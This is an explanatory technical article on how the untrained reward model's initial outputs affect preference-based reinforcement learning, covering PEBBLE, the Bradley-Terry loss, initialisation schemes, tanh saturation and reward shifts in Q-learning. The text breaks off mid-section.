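# Initialisation of learned reward models in preference-based reinforcement learning

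## How an agent learns from comparisons, and where the untrained reward model enters

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An engineer normally has to write the reward as a formula, which is very hard to do well for tasks such as cooking or driving. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher instead watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such choices to predict a reward for whatever the agent does, and the agent trains on those predictions.

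Before the first choice arrives, the untrained reward model assigns a reward to every situation, because a neural network always produces an output. These rewards have no connection to the task. Their effect on the agent depends on when and how they reach it.

### States, actions and Q-functions

At each time step the agent observes a state (for a simulated robot, typically the positions and speeds of its joints) and chooses an action, such as how hard to drive each joint. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses γ = 0.99.

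A Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The agent does not know this function and estimates it with another neural network, the Q-network, by repeatedly moving the estimate towards a target:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is its value, which the agent computes from its own Q-estimates. The reward model's output replaces r. An incorrect reward at one state therefore affects V and so raises or lowers the Q-values of every state that leads to it.

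Two standard algorithms recur in this literature. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a Q-network and a policy network together, works with continuous actions, and gives the policy a bonus for staying random. Deep Q-learning (DQN) estimates Q for each of a few discrete actions and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, so it needs no policy network. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they sample repeatedly.

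### From choices to rewards

The clips in a comparison are segments: runs of consecutive states and actions, all of one length. Lee and colleagues use 50 steps for simulated walking robots and 25 for a simulated robot arm. To connect a teacher's choice to rewards, nearly all methods use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's prediction. The probability that the teacher prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ⁰ is then

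$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training the reward model is then ordinary classification. The label y is (1, 0) if the teacher prefers σ⁰, (0, 1) if the teacher prefers σ¹, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The model's weights change so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

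$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\big)$$

A prediction of 50% gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69. A prediction of 95% gives a loss of about 0.05 if the teacher agrees and about 3 if the teacher disagrees, so confident errors dominate the loss.

In most published experiments the teacher is a program, called a scripted teacher, that adds up a hidden true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. This lets researchers run thousands of comparisons cheaply and then score the agent on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also built scripted teachers that make mistakes, skip pairs or give too much weight to the end of a segment, because people do these things.

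### The PEBBLE loop

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published PEBBLE in 2021, and it has become the usual base for later work. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for coping with wrong labels, calls it the most widely adopted backbone in the field. *SURF* (2022), which supplements a small set of labels with unlabelled clips, builds on it, and *PRIMT* (2025), which takes its feedback from foundation models, builds every method it compares on PEBBLE.

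1. The agent explores without a teacher, a phase known as unsupervised pretraining. It lasts 10,000 steps in the B-Pref experiments. The agent's only reward is an intrinsic one that it computes for itself: the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states in a comparison set. States far from anything seen before pay most. The transitions go into the replay buffer.
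2. The algorithm draws pairs of segments from the buffer and the teacher labels them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The algorithm goes back through the buffer and replaces every stored reward with the updated model's prediction. This is relabelling.
5. SAC updates the Q-network and the policy on the relabelled transitions while the agent keeps acting. New transitions get their rewards from the current reward model.
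6. After a fixed interval the teacher labels another batch, and the loop continues from there until the budget of comparisons runs out.

PEBBLE pretrains the policy because a random policy produces clips that all look alike, so a teacher's choice between them conveys little. It relabels stored experience because SAC keeps reusing it. Without relabelling, the buffer would mix rewards from many outdated versions of the reward model, and the Q-network would be trained on all of them at once. According to Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE keeps the policy after pretraining but resets the Q-network, whose estimates up to then concern novelty rather than the task.

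The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each has three layers of 256 units and a final tanh function that keeps its output between −1 and 1. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that the networks start from different random weights and train on different random batches of the same labels, and that the agent receives the mean of their predictions.

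### When the initial rewards reach the agent

During pretraining, the agent learns from its novelty bonus, and the reward model plays no part in what it learns. In the pseudocode of *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses a vision-language model as the teacher, the algorithm neither queries nor trains a reward model during warm-up. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the agent uses intrinsic rewards to fill the buffer until the teacher's preferences become available.

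In Lee and colleagues' pseudocode for PEBBLE, a feedback session comes before the policy update in the main loop, so the reward model has already learned from one batch of labels when SAC first trains on predicted rewards. This assumes that the iteration counter starts at zero. An implementation that waited a full interval before its first session would train the agent on the untrained model's rewards in the meantime. In PEBBLE, then, the raw initial rewards never serve as the agent's reward and affect it only indirectly.

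One way an untrained reward model can affect learning is through the choice of queries. The released *B-Pref* code offers uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling. Uniform sampling ignores the reward model. The other two rank candidate pairs by how uncertain the model's predictions are, and before any training that uncertainty reflects only the random initial weights. A program that picks its first batch uniformly, whatever rule it uses later, prevents those weights from influencing the choice of queries in the first session, when that influence would matter most.

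The initial weights can also affect the agent through the predicted rewards, whatever the sampling rule. The first update starts from those weights and changes predictions only as far as the first labels require. In the smallest label budget that *SURF* uses for walking robots, the teacher gives 100 labels in total, ten per session. Ten pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 1,000 steps, while the pretraining phase has put 10,000 into the buffer. Relabelling then assigns a predicted reward to all of them. At least nine in ten of those steps never appeared in a comparison, so their rewards combine what the network extrapolates from the ten labels with what it output before the update. For two of the robots, the agent trains on these predictions for 20,000 steps before the teacher gives more labels.

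*Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023), the paper that deals most directly with the problem, claims that uneven initial rewards heavily bias the trajectories that the teacher sees. When training follows PEBBLE's order, this bias can arise through uncertainty-based selection, or from the second session on, once the agent has spent some time following a barely trained model. It cannot arise through the agent's behaviour before the first session, because the novelty bonus alone governs that behaviour.

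Other methods may be more exposed to the untrained reward model. In the general procedure for preference-based learning, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, the agent first maximises predicted rewards and turns to the labels afterwards. An agent that follows this order literally, with no pretraining phase, pursues an untrained model's rewards from its first update. Starting values can also matter again mid-run, if the reward model is reset. Heo and colleagues, in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, found that models overfit to early feedback, so their method selectively resets the reward estimator and its Q-function during training.

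### Why few comparisons settle so little

A comparison of two 50-step segments involves up to 100 predicted rewards, but it shows only which segment's rewards should have the larger sum, not which steps made the difference. The reward model has 65,536 weights between each pair of consecutive 256-unit layers, so many different settings of its weights will fit a hundred such comparisons.

Training on a comparison can leave some rewards at their initial values. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, with a separately adjustable reward for each, and the teacher wants the agent to be in A. The teacher compares a segment that visits A and B with one that visits B and C, and prefers the first. The label means that r(A) + r(B) should exceed r(B) + r(C). Since r(B) appears on both sides, it cancels, and the gradient of the loss with respect to r(B) is exactly zero. A gradient step therefore raises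 r(A), lowers r(C) by the same amount, and leaves r(B) unchanged.

Suppose the untrained model assigns rewards of 0.1 to A, 0.6 to B and 0 to C. After some training, the reward for A has risen to 0.4 and the reward for C has fallen to −0.3, so the model gives the teacher's choice a probability of 67%, up from 52%. The reward for B is still 0.6, so an agent that trains on these rewards will go to B and stay there, even though the model correctly ranks the only pair it has seen. In a real network the three states share weights, so training on A and C usually changes the reward for B too. That change depends on how the network happens to relate the three states, and the teacher has given no information about this.

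Verma and Kambhampati call this problem degeneracy, in which significantly different reward models explain the same preferences equally well but lead to very different policies. They expect it to get worse with fewer queries. Their extreme case, taken from inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from observed behaviour), is the function that gives zero reward everywhere. Every policy then has the same return, so every policy is optimal, including a random one and the one the teacher has in mind. They conclude that the all-zero function is always a solution, however many queries the teacher answers.

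This argument is right for observed behaviour but needs a correction for comparisons. An all-zero model predicts 50% for every pair, so it has a loss of 0.69 on every label that names a winner, and any model that ranks the pairs correctly has a lower loss. The all-zero model achieves the best possible fit only if the teacher declares every pair a tie. Training on real choices will therefore move the model away from zero. The argument still applies where the labels give no information, because a reward of zero fits exactly as well there as 0.6 or −0.9.

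The tanh bound narrows the set of candidates somewhat. Liang and colleagues say they use it because several reward functions can fit the same preferences, while Lee and colleagues cite stability. Without a bound, a model that ranks every pair correctly could always lower its loss further by doubling all its rewards, so the rewards could grow without limit. But in the toy case all the rewards lie well inside the range from −1 to 1, so the bound does not affect B.

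### Weights, predicted rewards and policy

Researchers use "initialisation" for several different objects, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Initialisation can mean setting the starting values of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Standard methods such as Xavier-uniform and Kaiming-uniform draw each weight at random from a range that depends on the size of the layer. "Uniform" describes the distribution of the weights, but people mistakenly expect the rewards to be uniform.

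It can mean the predicted rewards, which the network outputs for the states of a particular environment. The loss and the Q-function receive these rewards. Verma and Kambhampati plotted them for a 15-by-15 grid after Kaiming-uniform initialisation and found them "patchy", with peaks at certain cells and a gradual decline around them. In a constant start, the model predicts nearly the same reward for every state. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution does not produce this.

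"Initialisation" can also refer to the policy. Liang and colleagues use "policy initialization" both for training the agent to imitate an expert and for PEBBLE's unsupervised pretraining, and *PRIMT* likewise describes pretraining as a way to initialise the policy. A better starting policy gives the teacher more varied clips to compare, but it does not change the untrained reward model's predictions. Cheng and colleagues list the policy, the Q-network and the reward model as separate things that a method may carry over from pretraining, of which PEBBLE carries over only the policy.

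The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. A run's seed, the number that fixes its random draws, usually determines the reward model's weights, the policy's weights and the agent's exploratory actions. Verma and Kambhampati, whose own tests are on small gridworlds, report that PEBBLE's results depend strongly on the seed. A large difference in results between seeds shows that something random at the start matters a good deal. To attribute that difference to the reward model, an experimenter has to change the initial rewards and hold the rest fixed.

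## How the level and spread of initial rewards affect learning from comparisons

To vary only the initial rewards between runs, an experimenter needs to measure their level and spread. The level is the average predicted reward over a stated set of states, and the spread is the standard deviation of one reward model's predictions over the same set. A large spread makes an untrained model rank segments confidently. The level cancels out of most comparisons, so the teacher's choices cannot correct it.

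### Measuring the initial rewards

*Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) studies untrained classifiers, but its method also applies to reward models. An untrained network's output depends on two independent sources of randomness, the input and the weights. The paper averages over inputs with the weights held fixed, and separately over many draws of the weights. For a reward model, averaging over inputs gives the level and spread of the rewards for one seed, and new draws of the weights show how much the level varies between seeds.

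In PEBBLE, a good time to measure is the end of unsupervised pretraining, just before the first labels.

1. Take a fixed sample of state-action pairs from the buffer. Take a second, held-out sample of states that the agent has not visited, for instance from an agent trained on the true reward.
2. Draw the reward model's weights from one seed. Record the mean and standard deviation of its predictions on each sample, before and after the final tanh.
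3. Repeat with many seeds on the same two samples. The standard deviation of the recorded levels is the variation between seeds.
4. Draw random pairs of segments from the buffer and record the difference between their summed rewards, because this difference is what enters the loss.

The held-out sample matters because a model can be nearly flat on the states in the buffer but uneven on others, which a learning agent soon visits. Verma and Kambhampati show initial rewards for three seeds, which is enough to see that the rewards differ between seeds but too few to estimate the spread precisely. If levels follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three seeds runs from about half the estimate to six times it. With 20 seeds, it runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. The extra seeds take very little compute because initial predictions need no training.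 Verma and Kambhampati's grids also show the highest reward over the actions available in each cell, so an average of those values would overstate the level.

Each network in an ensemble needs its own measurement because each has its own loss. Averaging the three networks' rewards typically reduces the spread to about 58% (1/√3) of a single network's.

### What weight schemes control

Xavier initialisation gives the weights of a layer with $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs a variance of $2/(n_{in}+n_{out})$. Kaiming initialisation uses $2/n_{in}$ to compensate for ReLU units outputting zero for negative inputs. Orthogonal initialisation chooses weight matrices that preserve the length of the vectors they multiply. All three keep signals and gradients from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers.

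Xavier and orthogonal initialisation are meant to keep differences between inputs from disappearing within the network, so the outputs should differ too. A square orthogonal matrix, for example, preserves the distance between any two inputs exactly. The uneven grids that Verma and Kambhampati found under both schemes are therefore expected.

Francazi and colleagues derive how uneven the outputs are in a simple case: one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases, and independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. If the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n_{in}$, then before any final tanh

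$$\text{variance of the level between seeds} = \frac{\sigma_w^4}{2\pi}, \qquad \text{spread}^2 = \frac{\sigma_w^4(\pi-1)}{2\pi}$$

Kaiming initialisation sets $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. The level then varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.80, and the spread within each seed is 1.17. The variance between seeds is therefore 0.47 times the variance within a seed.

Depth raises this ratio. For three ReLU layers, the depth of PEBBLE's reward model, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.10 for the level and a spread of 0.89, so the ratio is about 1.5. Inputs that are not centred on zero also raise it. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) notes that ReLU networks tend to compute a constant function in the limit of infinite width and depth. A very deep reward model would therefore start out nearly constant by accident, but at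 a different level for each seed.

Other design choices change the level without removing the spread. With centred inputs and an antisymmetric activation such as tanh in the hidden layers, the level is close to zero for every seed. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that placing normalisation layers after the activation gives "neutral" classifiers, which initially assign about half the inputs to each class, while placing them before it often gives classifiers that strongly favour one class. A neutral classifier can still be confident about individual inputs. The 2023 paper has a stricter condition, under which the network is equally confident about every input, which is closer to a constant start. Random weights approach this condition only as the output variance goes to zero.

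The choice of scheme also greatly changes the size of the initial rewards. The standard linear layer in PyTorch, a deep-learning library, draws weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n_{in}}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_{in}}$. Their variance is $1/(3n_{in})$, a sixth of Kaiming's. For 30 inputs of unit variance and three layers of 256 ReLU units, the same wide-network calculation, with PyTorch's random biases included, gives a spread of about 0.025 and a between-seed standard deviation of about 0.05 for the level. That spread is about 35 times smaller than under Kaiming weights. It can be larger with real inputs, because the outputs grow roughly in proportion to the inputs and joint speeds may not have unit variance.

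### How spread becomes confidence

The Bradley-Terry probability that one segment is preferred to another is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first segment's summed reward minus the second's. If both segments have 50 steps and the first's reward is higher by an average of 0.1 per step, $d$ is 5 and the untrained model gives the first segment a 99.3% chance of being preferred, although nothing about the task supports that figure.

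The difference in total reward between two segments is the average per-step difference multiplied by the segment length, which varies between experiments. The robot-arm tasks in *PEBBLE* (2021) use 10 steps, while *PRIMT* uses 100, which is also the default in imitation, an open-source library for reward learning. An average difference of 0.1 per step therefore adds up to 1 over 10 steps and 10 over 100 steps.

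| Steps per segment | Where used | d | Probability for the favoured segment | Loss if the teacher agrees | Loss if the teacher disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | *PEBBLE*, robot arm | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 25 | Lee and colleagues, robot arm | 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.079 | 2.579 |
| 50 | Lee and colleagues, walking robots | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| 100 | *PRIMT*; imitation | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 10.00005 |

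A reward model that initially predicts the same reward everywhere gives d = 0, a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693 at every segment length, whichever segment the teacher picks. A randomly initialised model ranks the two segments correctly about half the time, so its average loss on 50-step segments is about 2.5.

The value of d depends on both the spread and how rewards change within a segment. Suppose the spread is 0.1. If every step's reward were independent of its neighbours, the typical difference between two 50-step sums would be 0.1 × √100, or 1. If each segment kept a single reward throughout, it would be 50 × √2 × 0.1, or about 7. Consecutive robot states resemble each other, so real segments should lie between these values, but finding out where requires measuring d directly. Even the small spread of 0.025 from PyTorch's default weights could give a typical difference of up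 to 1.8, which corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 86%.

### What confident guesses do to the first updates

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient of the loss for one comparison as a product. With d now the preferred segment's sum minus the rejected one's, and R for the summed rewards,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = (\sigma(d)-1)\,\nabla(R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}})$$

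The size of the first factor is the comparison's weight in training. In the 50-step example, this weight is 0.007 if the teacher agrees with the initial ranking and 0.993 if the teacher disagrees. With a constant initial reward, it is 0.5 for every label.

If half the initial rankings are wrong, the average weight is 0.5 with or without spread, but spread moves nearly all of the weight onto the pairs the model ranked wrongly. The teacher's answers on the other pairs have almost no effect. The model ranked those pairs correctly by chance, and the arbitrary rewards behind the rankings barely change. In a first session of ten labels, about five would produce nearly all of the change in the reward model.

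The second factor can be small even when the weight is large. Two similar segments change the network's parameters in nearly opposite ways, so the changes almost cancel. Xie and colleagues showed this in language-model reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients grew with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. Dividing each pair's contribution by that distance raised accuracy on one benchmark's reasoning category by more than 5%. They did not test control tasks, but the formula is the same, and Verma and Kambhampati remark that many early queries show two extremely similar clips. An untrained model may rank such a pair wrongly, receive the right label and hardly change. A weight of 0.5 does not guarantee learning either, because the second factor is zero in a network whose parameters are all zero.

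### Changing the scale or the margin

A difference of 5 between two segments' summed rewards gives a preference probability of 99.3% only because the Bradley-Terry model sets the noise scale to 1 by convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives that model from a more general one in which the difference between two rewards has logistic noise of scale s. With s = 50, which is equivalent to comparing average rewards instead of sums for 50-step segments, the same pair would get 52.5%. However, this scale would limit the model later in training. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the averages can differ by at most 2, so the model could never assign more than 88% to any choice, however clear.

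Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, leave the scale alone and change the target, because the ordinary loss rewards ever greater confidence on a few labels. They replace the label (1, 0) with (1 − ε, ε), and the loss is then lowest at a finite difference:

$$d = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With the paper's setting of ε = 0.05, the smoothed loss is lowest at d = 2.94 when the teacher agrees with the initial ranking, or 0.059 per step over 50 steps. An initial difference of 5 is already above this, so the smoothed loss pushes d down with a weight of 0.043, while the ordinary loss pushes it slightly further up with a weight of 0.007. When the teacher disagrees, the smoothed loss has a weight of 0.943, nearly as large as that of the ordinary loss. Smoothing therefore still corrects wrong initial rankings, and it weakly reduces excess confidence in those that happen to be right.

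Removing this smoothing from the full method lowered the return on a running task from 713.5 to 609.2 and the success rate on a window-opening task from 65% to 50%. Bai and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting, and found that tasks with fewer labels gained from a larger ε. They did not vary the initial rewards, so their results cannot show how much of the gain, if any, comes from correcting poor initial rewards.

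Safeguards against noisy labels and numerical overflow can make a poor initial reward model harder to correct. In the imitation library, the programmer can assume that a fraction of the labels are random. If that fraction is 10% and the model gives the wrong segment a 99.3% chance of being preferred, the loss falls from 5.0 to 2.9, but the weight on the correcting label drops from 0.993 to 0.11 because the loss allows for the chance that the label is random. The library also clips the difference between two segments' summed rewards at 50 to avoid overflow. A clipped value has no gradient, so a label could not correct a pair that the initial model misranked by more than 50. At the default length of 100 steps, this requires an average reward difference of more than 0.5 per step.

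The library's main protection is extra training of the reward model before the agent starts to learn. By default, the library collects about a tenth of the comparisons from a randomly initialised agent and trains the reward model on them for 200 times the usual number of passes. According to the documentation, this is meant to help avoid "irreversibly learning a bad policy from an untrained reward". Repeated passes can reverse a wrong ranking even when each update is small.

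### Why comparisons cannot correct the level

Add a constant c to every predicted reward. Over two segments of H steps, both sums rise by Hc:

$$\Big(\sum_t \hat r^1_t + Hc\Big) - \Big(\sum_t \hat r^0_t + Hc\Big) = \sum_t \hat r^1_t - \sum_t \hat r^0_t$$

Adding the same constant to every predicted reward leaves the probability, the loss and the gradient unchanged when both segments have the same length, even if the sums discount later steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states the same property for language models, where each answer has a single score. Two reward models with levels of −0.5 and 0.5 can therefore fit every label equally well, and more comparisons between segments of equal length will not distinguish them. The level still affects the agent, because its Q-values are sums of the rewards themselves.

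Francazi and colleagues (2023) found that training gradually removes a classifier's initial preference for one class, though it takes longer when the preference is stronger. Training on the labels corrects this preference because it causes errors. In a balanced two-class dataset, for example, a network that puts 90% of inputs in one class can be at most 60% accurate. A reward model, by contrast, has only one output, and the level of that output does not affect accuracy, so the loss does not correct it. The level may still drift during training because the weights that separate good segments from bad ones also affect the average, but this drift does not reflect what the teacher wants.

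The constant no longer cancels when segments differ in length. Suppose one segment has 50 steps, the other has 40 because the episode ended early, and every predicted reward is 0.4. The sums are 20 and 16, so the model gives the longer segment a 98.2% chance of being preferred. At a level of −0.4 it would favour the shorter one just as strongly, and at zero it would be neutral. Labels can now change the level, but they do so by making the model favour longer or shorter segments.

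Partly for this reason, researchers generally cut segments to the same length. The sampler in the imitation library never uses trajectories shorter than that length, and by default the library raises an error if episodes differ in length. Its documentation warns that the time at which an episode ends can leak information about the reward and seriously distort an evaluation.

### How tanh ties the level to the speed of learning

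The level affects training in another way when the reward model ends in a tanh. Let z be the network's raw output and $\hat r = \tanh(z)$ the predicted reward. The slope of tanh is

$$\frac{d\hat r}{dz} = 1 - \hat r^2$$

The slope is 1 at a reward of 0, 0.84 at 0.4, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. It multiplies the gradient for every step in a segment, so a model that starts with a constant reward of 0.4 has a gradient only 16% smaller than at 0. At 0.99 the gradient is 50 times smaller than at 0, even though both models give each segment in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred and have the same loss.

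How much this slows learning depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, a small slope shrinks both the change in the network's parameters and the effect of that change on the predicted reward. A reward of 0.99 would therefore move about 2,500 times more slowly than a reward of zero. Lee and colleagues train with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size and so largely undoes a uniform reduction in the gradients. The slope then shrinks only the effect of each parameter change, and the reward would move about 50 times more slowly. However, Adam does not correct the uneven weights that a spread in initial rewards gives to different comparisons in a batch.

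Saturation can also be missed unless the raw outputs are checked before the tanh. If a seed's raw outputs range from 3 to 5, its predicted rewards all lie between 0.995 and 1. With so little spread, the model looks like a good constant start, but its rewards will barely change during training. In the three-layer calculation with Kaiming weights, about 6% of predictions across seeds and inputs lie beyond ±0.99. With PyTorch's default weights and inputs of unit variance, practically none do.

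## How initial rewards steer exploration

Differences among the initial rewards lead the agent toward states unrelated to the task. Their overall level affects how readily the agent tries new actions and, where episodes can end early, how long it avoids ending them. In PEBBLE, both effects begin after the first preference labels.

### How a peak attracts the agent

SAC chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the temperature α sets the size of its bonus for acting randomly. At α = 0.1, an action whose Q-value is 0.5 higher than another's is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be chosen.

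It does not take a very high peak to produce such a gap. Suppose the agent moves one cell per step, and a cell k steps away pays p more per step than everywhere else. A move in the wrong direction delays its arrival by two steps, so the Q-values of the right and wrong directions differ by

$$\frac{\gamma^k p}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma^{k+2} p}{1-\gamma} = \gamma^k p\,(1+\gamma)$$

With γ = 0.99 and a peak ten steps away, p = 0.28 gives a gap of 0.5.

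Very small peaks in the initial reward affect SAC less than DQN. With four actions and α = 0.1, acting uniformly at random earns an entropy bonus of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 per step, which an agent gives up if it goes to one cell and stays there. PyTorch's default weights would rarely produce a peak high enough to make up for this loss, but Kaiming weights, which have a much larger spread, would produce many. A broad region of slightly higher reward can still attract a SAC agent, because the agent can move at random without leaving it. DQN has no such threshold, since its greedy policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value, however small the difference.

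Verma and Kambhampati trained a DQN agent on a 7-by-7 grid and found that it performed significantly better when the random initial rewards happened to point towards the goal. They illustrate this with individual seeds but do not measure how closely the initial rewards predict the final return.

### What the teacher sees

An agent that settles near a peak in the learned reward fills the replay buffer with clips of its behaviour there. Data from unsupervised pretraining stay in the buffer and preserve some variety. After 10,000 steps of pretraining and 20,000 further steps, uniform sampling draws both clips in a pair from the later steps 44% of the time. Methods that query only the current policy's behaviour lose this variety sooner.

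*PB^2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows an agent becoming trapped in this way on a two-dimensional navigation task. The paper compares its method with query-policy alignment (QPA), which takes its queries from the current policy. After the same four comparisons, both reward models assigned higher rewards to the upper left of the map. After 20 comparisons, the QPA agent was still there, while the PB^2 agent had found a path to the region with high true reward. The example does not isolate the effect of random weights, because four labels had already influenced the misleading rewards. But an agent that follows a wrong peak in the learned reward collects the same uninformative clips whether the peak came from the initial weights or from a few labels.

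The method trains three agents on one shared reward model. One agent only maximises the predicted reward. The other two also receive a bonus for visiting states that reveal which agent is acting, provided their predicted return stays above 90% of the first agent's. With four comparisons on the navigation task, the method's mean return over five seeds was −211, against −406 for QPA and −324 for PEBBLE. With ten comparisons, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. The standard deviations are large, but the results suggest that varied behaviour helps most when there are fewest labels, which is when the initial rewards have most influence.

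How much harm similar clips do depends on the teacher. On a walking task, Driss and colleagues made the scripted teacher answer at random whenever the two returns differed by less than 10%. Their method then reached a return of about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With a teacher that never made mistakes, their method and QPA performed about equally well. A perfect scripted teacher can correctly rank two nearly identical clips, but a person often can't, so experiments with perfect teachers probably understate the harm from a bad initial peak.

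Correcting the reward model does not immediately correct the agent's behaviour. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) use "policy bias" for the tendency of each new policy to resemble the one it developed from, even after the reward has changed. Relabelling does not change the policy, so they train a new one from scratch after every reward update and ask the teacher to compare clips from different policies. With their settings for a four-legged robot, this takes about 4.9 million simulated steps for every ten queries, which is practical only with a fast simulator. Driss and colleagues instead copy the first agent's networks to the others after each feedback session and rely on the bonus to separate them again.

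### How a constant affects Q-learning

A constant reward c has no peaks, but it still contributes to every Q-value. In a task that never ends, it is worth

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

A constant reward c gives an infinite-horizon discounted return of c/(1 − γ), which is 40 for γ = 0.99 and c = 0.4, the constant that Verma and Kambhampati use. Q-networks usually start near zero, so the Q-values of the actions that the agent tries have to rise by about 40 to reach this return.

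In a simple example, a single state has two actions, left and right, which both return to that state and give a reward of c. The Q-values start at zero. The agent always takes the action with the higher Q-value and goes left when they are equal. Each update moves the Q-value halfway to its target.

| Step | Action at c = 0.4 | Q(left), Q(right) | Action at c = −0.4 | Q(left), Q(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
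| 1 | left | 0.20, 0 | left | −0.20, 0 |
| 2 | left | 0.40, 0 | right | −0.20, −0.20 |
| 3 | left | 0.60, 0 | left | −0.40, −0.20 |
| 4 | left | 0.79, 0 | right | −0.40, −0.40 |

With the positive constant, the agent goes left forever. It alternates between the two actions with the negative constant, because the one it has just tried looks worse than the other.

Now suppose that the true reward for going right is 0.1 higher than for going left. With c = 0.4, the agent can discover this only through random actions. Once Q(left) has reached 40, the agent needs to go right nine times before Q(right) exceeds Q(left).

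Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to starting from different Q-values. Write Q = Q′ + b/(1−γ). The usual update moves Q(s, a) towards r + b + γ max Q, and subtracting b/(1−γ) from both sides gives

$$Q'(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a')$$

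Adding a constant b to every reward has the same effect on Q-learning as leaving the rewards unchanged and starting every Q-value b/(1−γ) lower, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a constant of 0.4 is equivalent to starting every Q-value 40 lower, and a constant of −0.4 to starting it 40 higher. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the agent explores differently while learning it.

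The equivalence is exact when the Q-values are stored in a table. For neural networks, Sun and colleagues assume that predictions for unfamiliar state-action pairs stay near zero. This assumption may soon fail under a constant reward, because a network can raise all its outputs, including the values of untried actions, through the biases of its last layer. The effect is probably weaker and shorter-lived in a Q-network than in the tabular case above.

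The level of the predicted rewards can also drift whenever the reward model trains. At γ = 0.99, a drift of 0.05 shifts the value of every state by 5, and the Q-network's estimates are inaccurate until it learns the change. Subtracting the average predicted reward before passing rewards to the agent avoids this shift.

### Experiments with shifted rewards

Sun and colleagues tested negative shifts with DQN on five tasks with rare rewards: driving an underpowered car up a hill, and four kinds of grid navigation. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration. They also tried random network distillation (RND), which adds a bonus for states where a trained network cannot yet predict the output of a fixed one. Almost every state is unfamiliar at the start, so the bonus acts like a positive constant, and DQN did worse with it than without it. The bonus helped once they shifted it so that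 it was never positive. The agent receives a novelty bonus only after reaching a new state, whereas a negative constant makes untried actions look better before the agent takes them.

All five tasks end when the agent reaches the goal, so a penalty on every step also makes finishing more attractive. Some of the improvement may come from this incentive rather than from optimism about untried actions.

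In a continuous-control experiment, one of three Q-networks, trained with reward shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, was chosen at random to guide the policy in each episode. This method beat TD3, a standard algorithm similar to SAC, on all five simulated robots. The result supports using a mixture of shifts, but it cannot show the effect of adding a single constant to the reward.

Positive shifts helped in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore. Adding 8 to every reward improved performance on most of the datasets, and a negative shift reduced it. Without exploration, the agent benefits from pessimistic value estimates for untried actions. In preference-based learning the agent has to explore, so these results favour a constant at or below zero. None of the experiments used rewards learned from comparisons.

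### When episodes can end

If the agent's behaviour can end an episode, a constant changes the best policy as well as the route to it. An episode of n steps at constant reward c is worth

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

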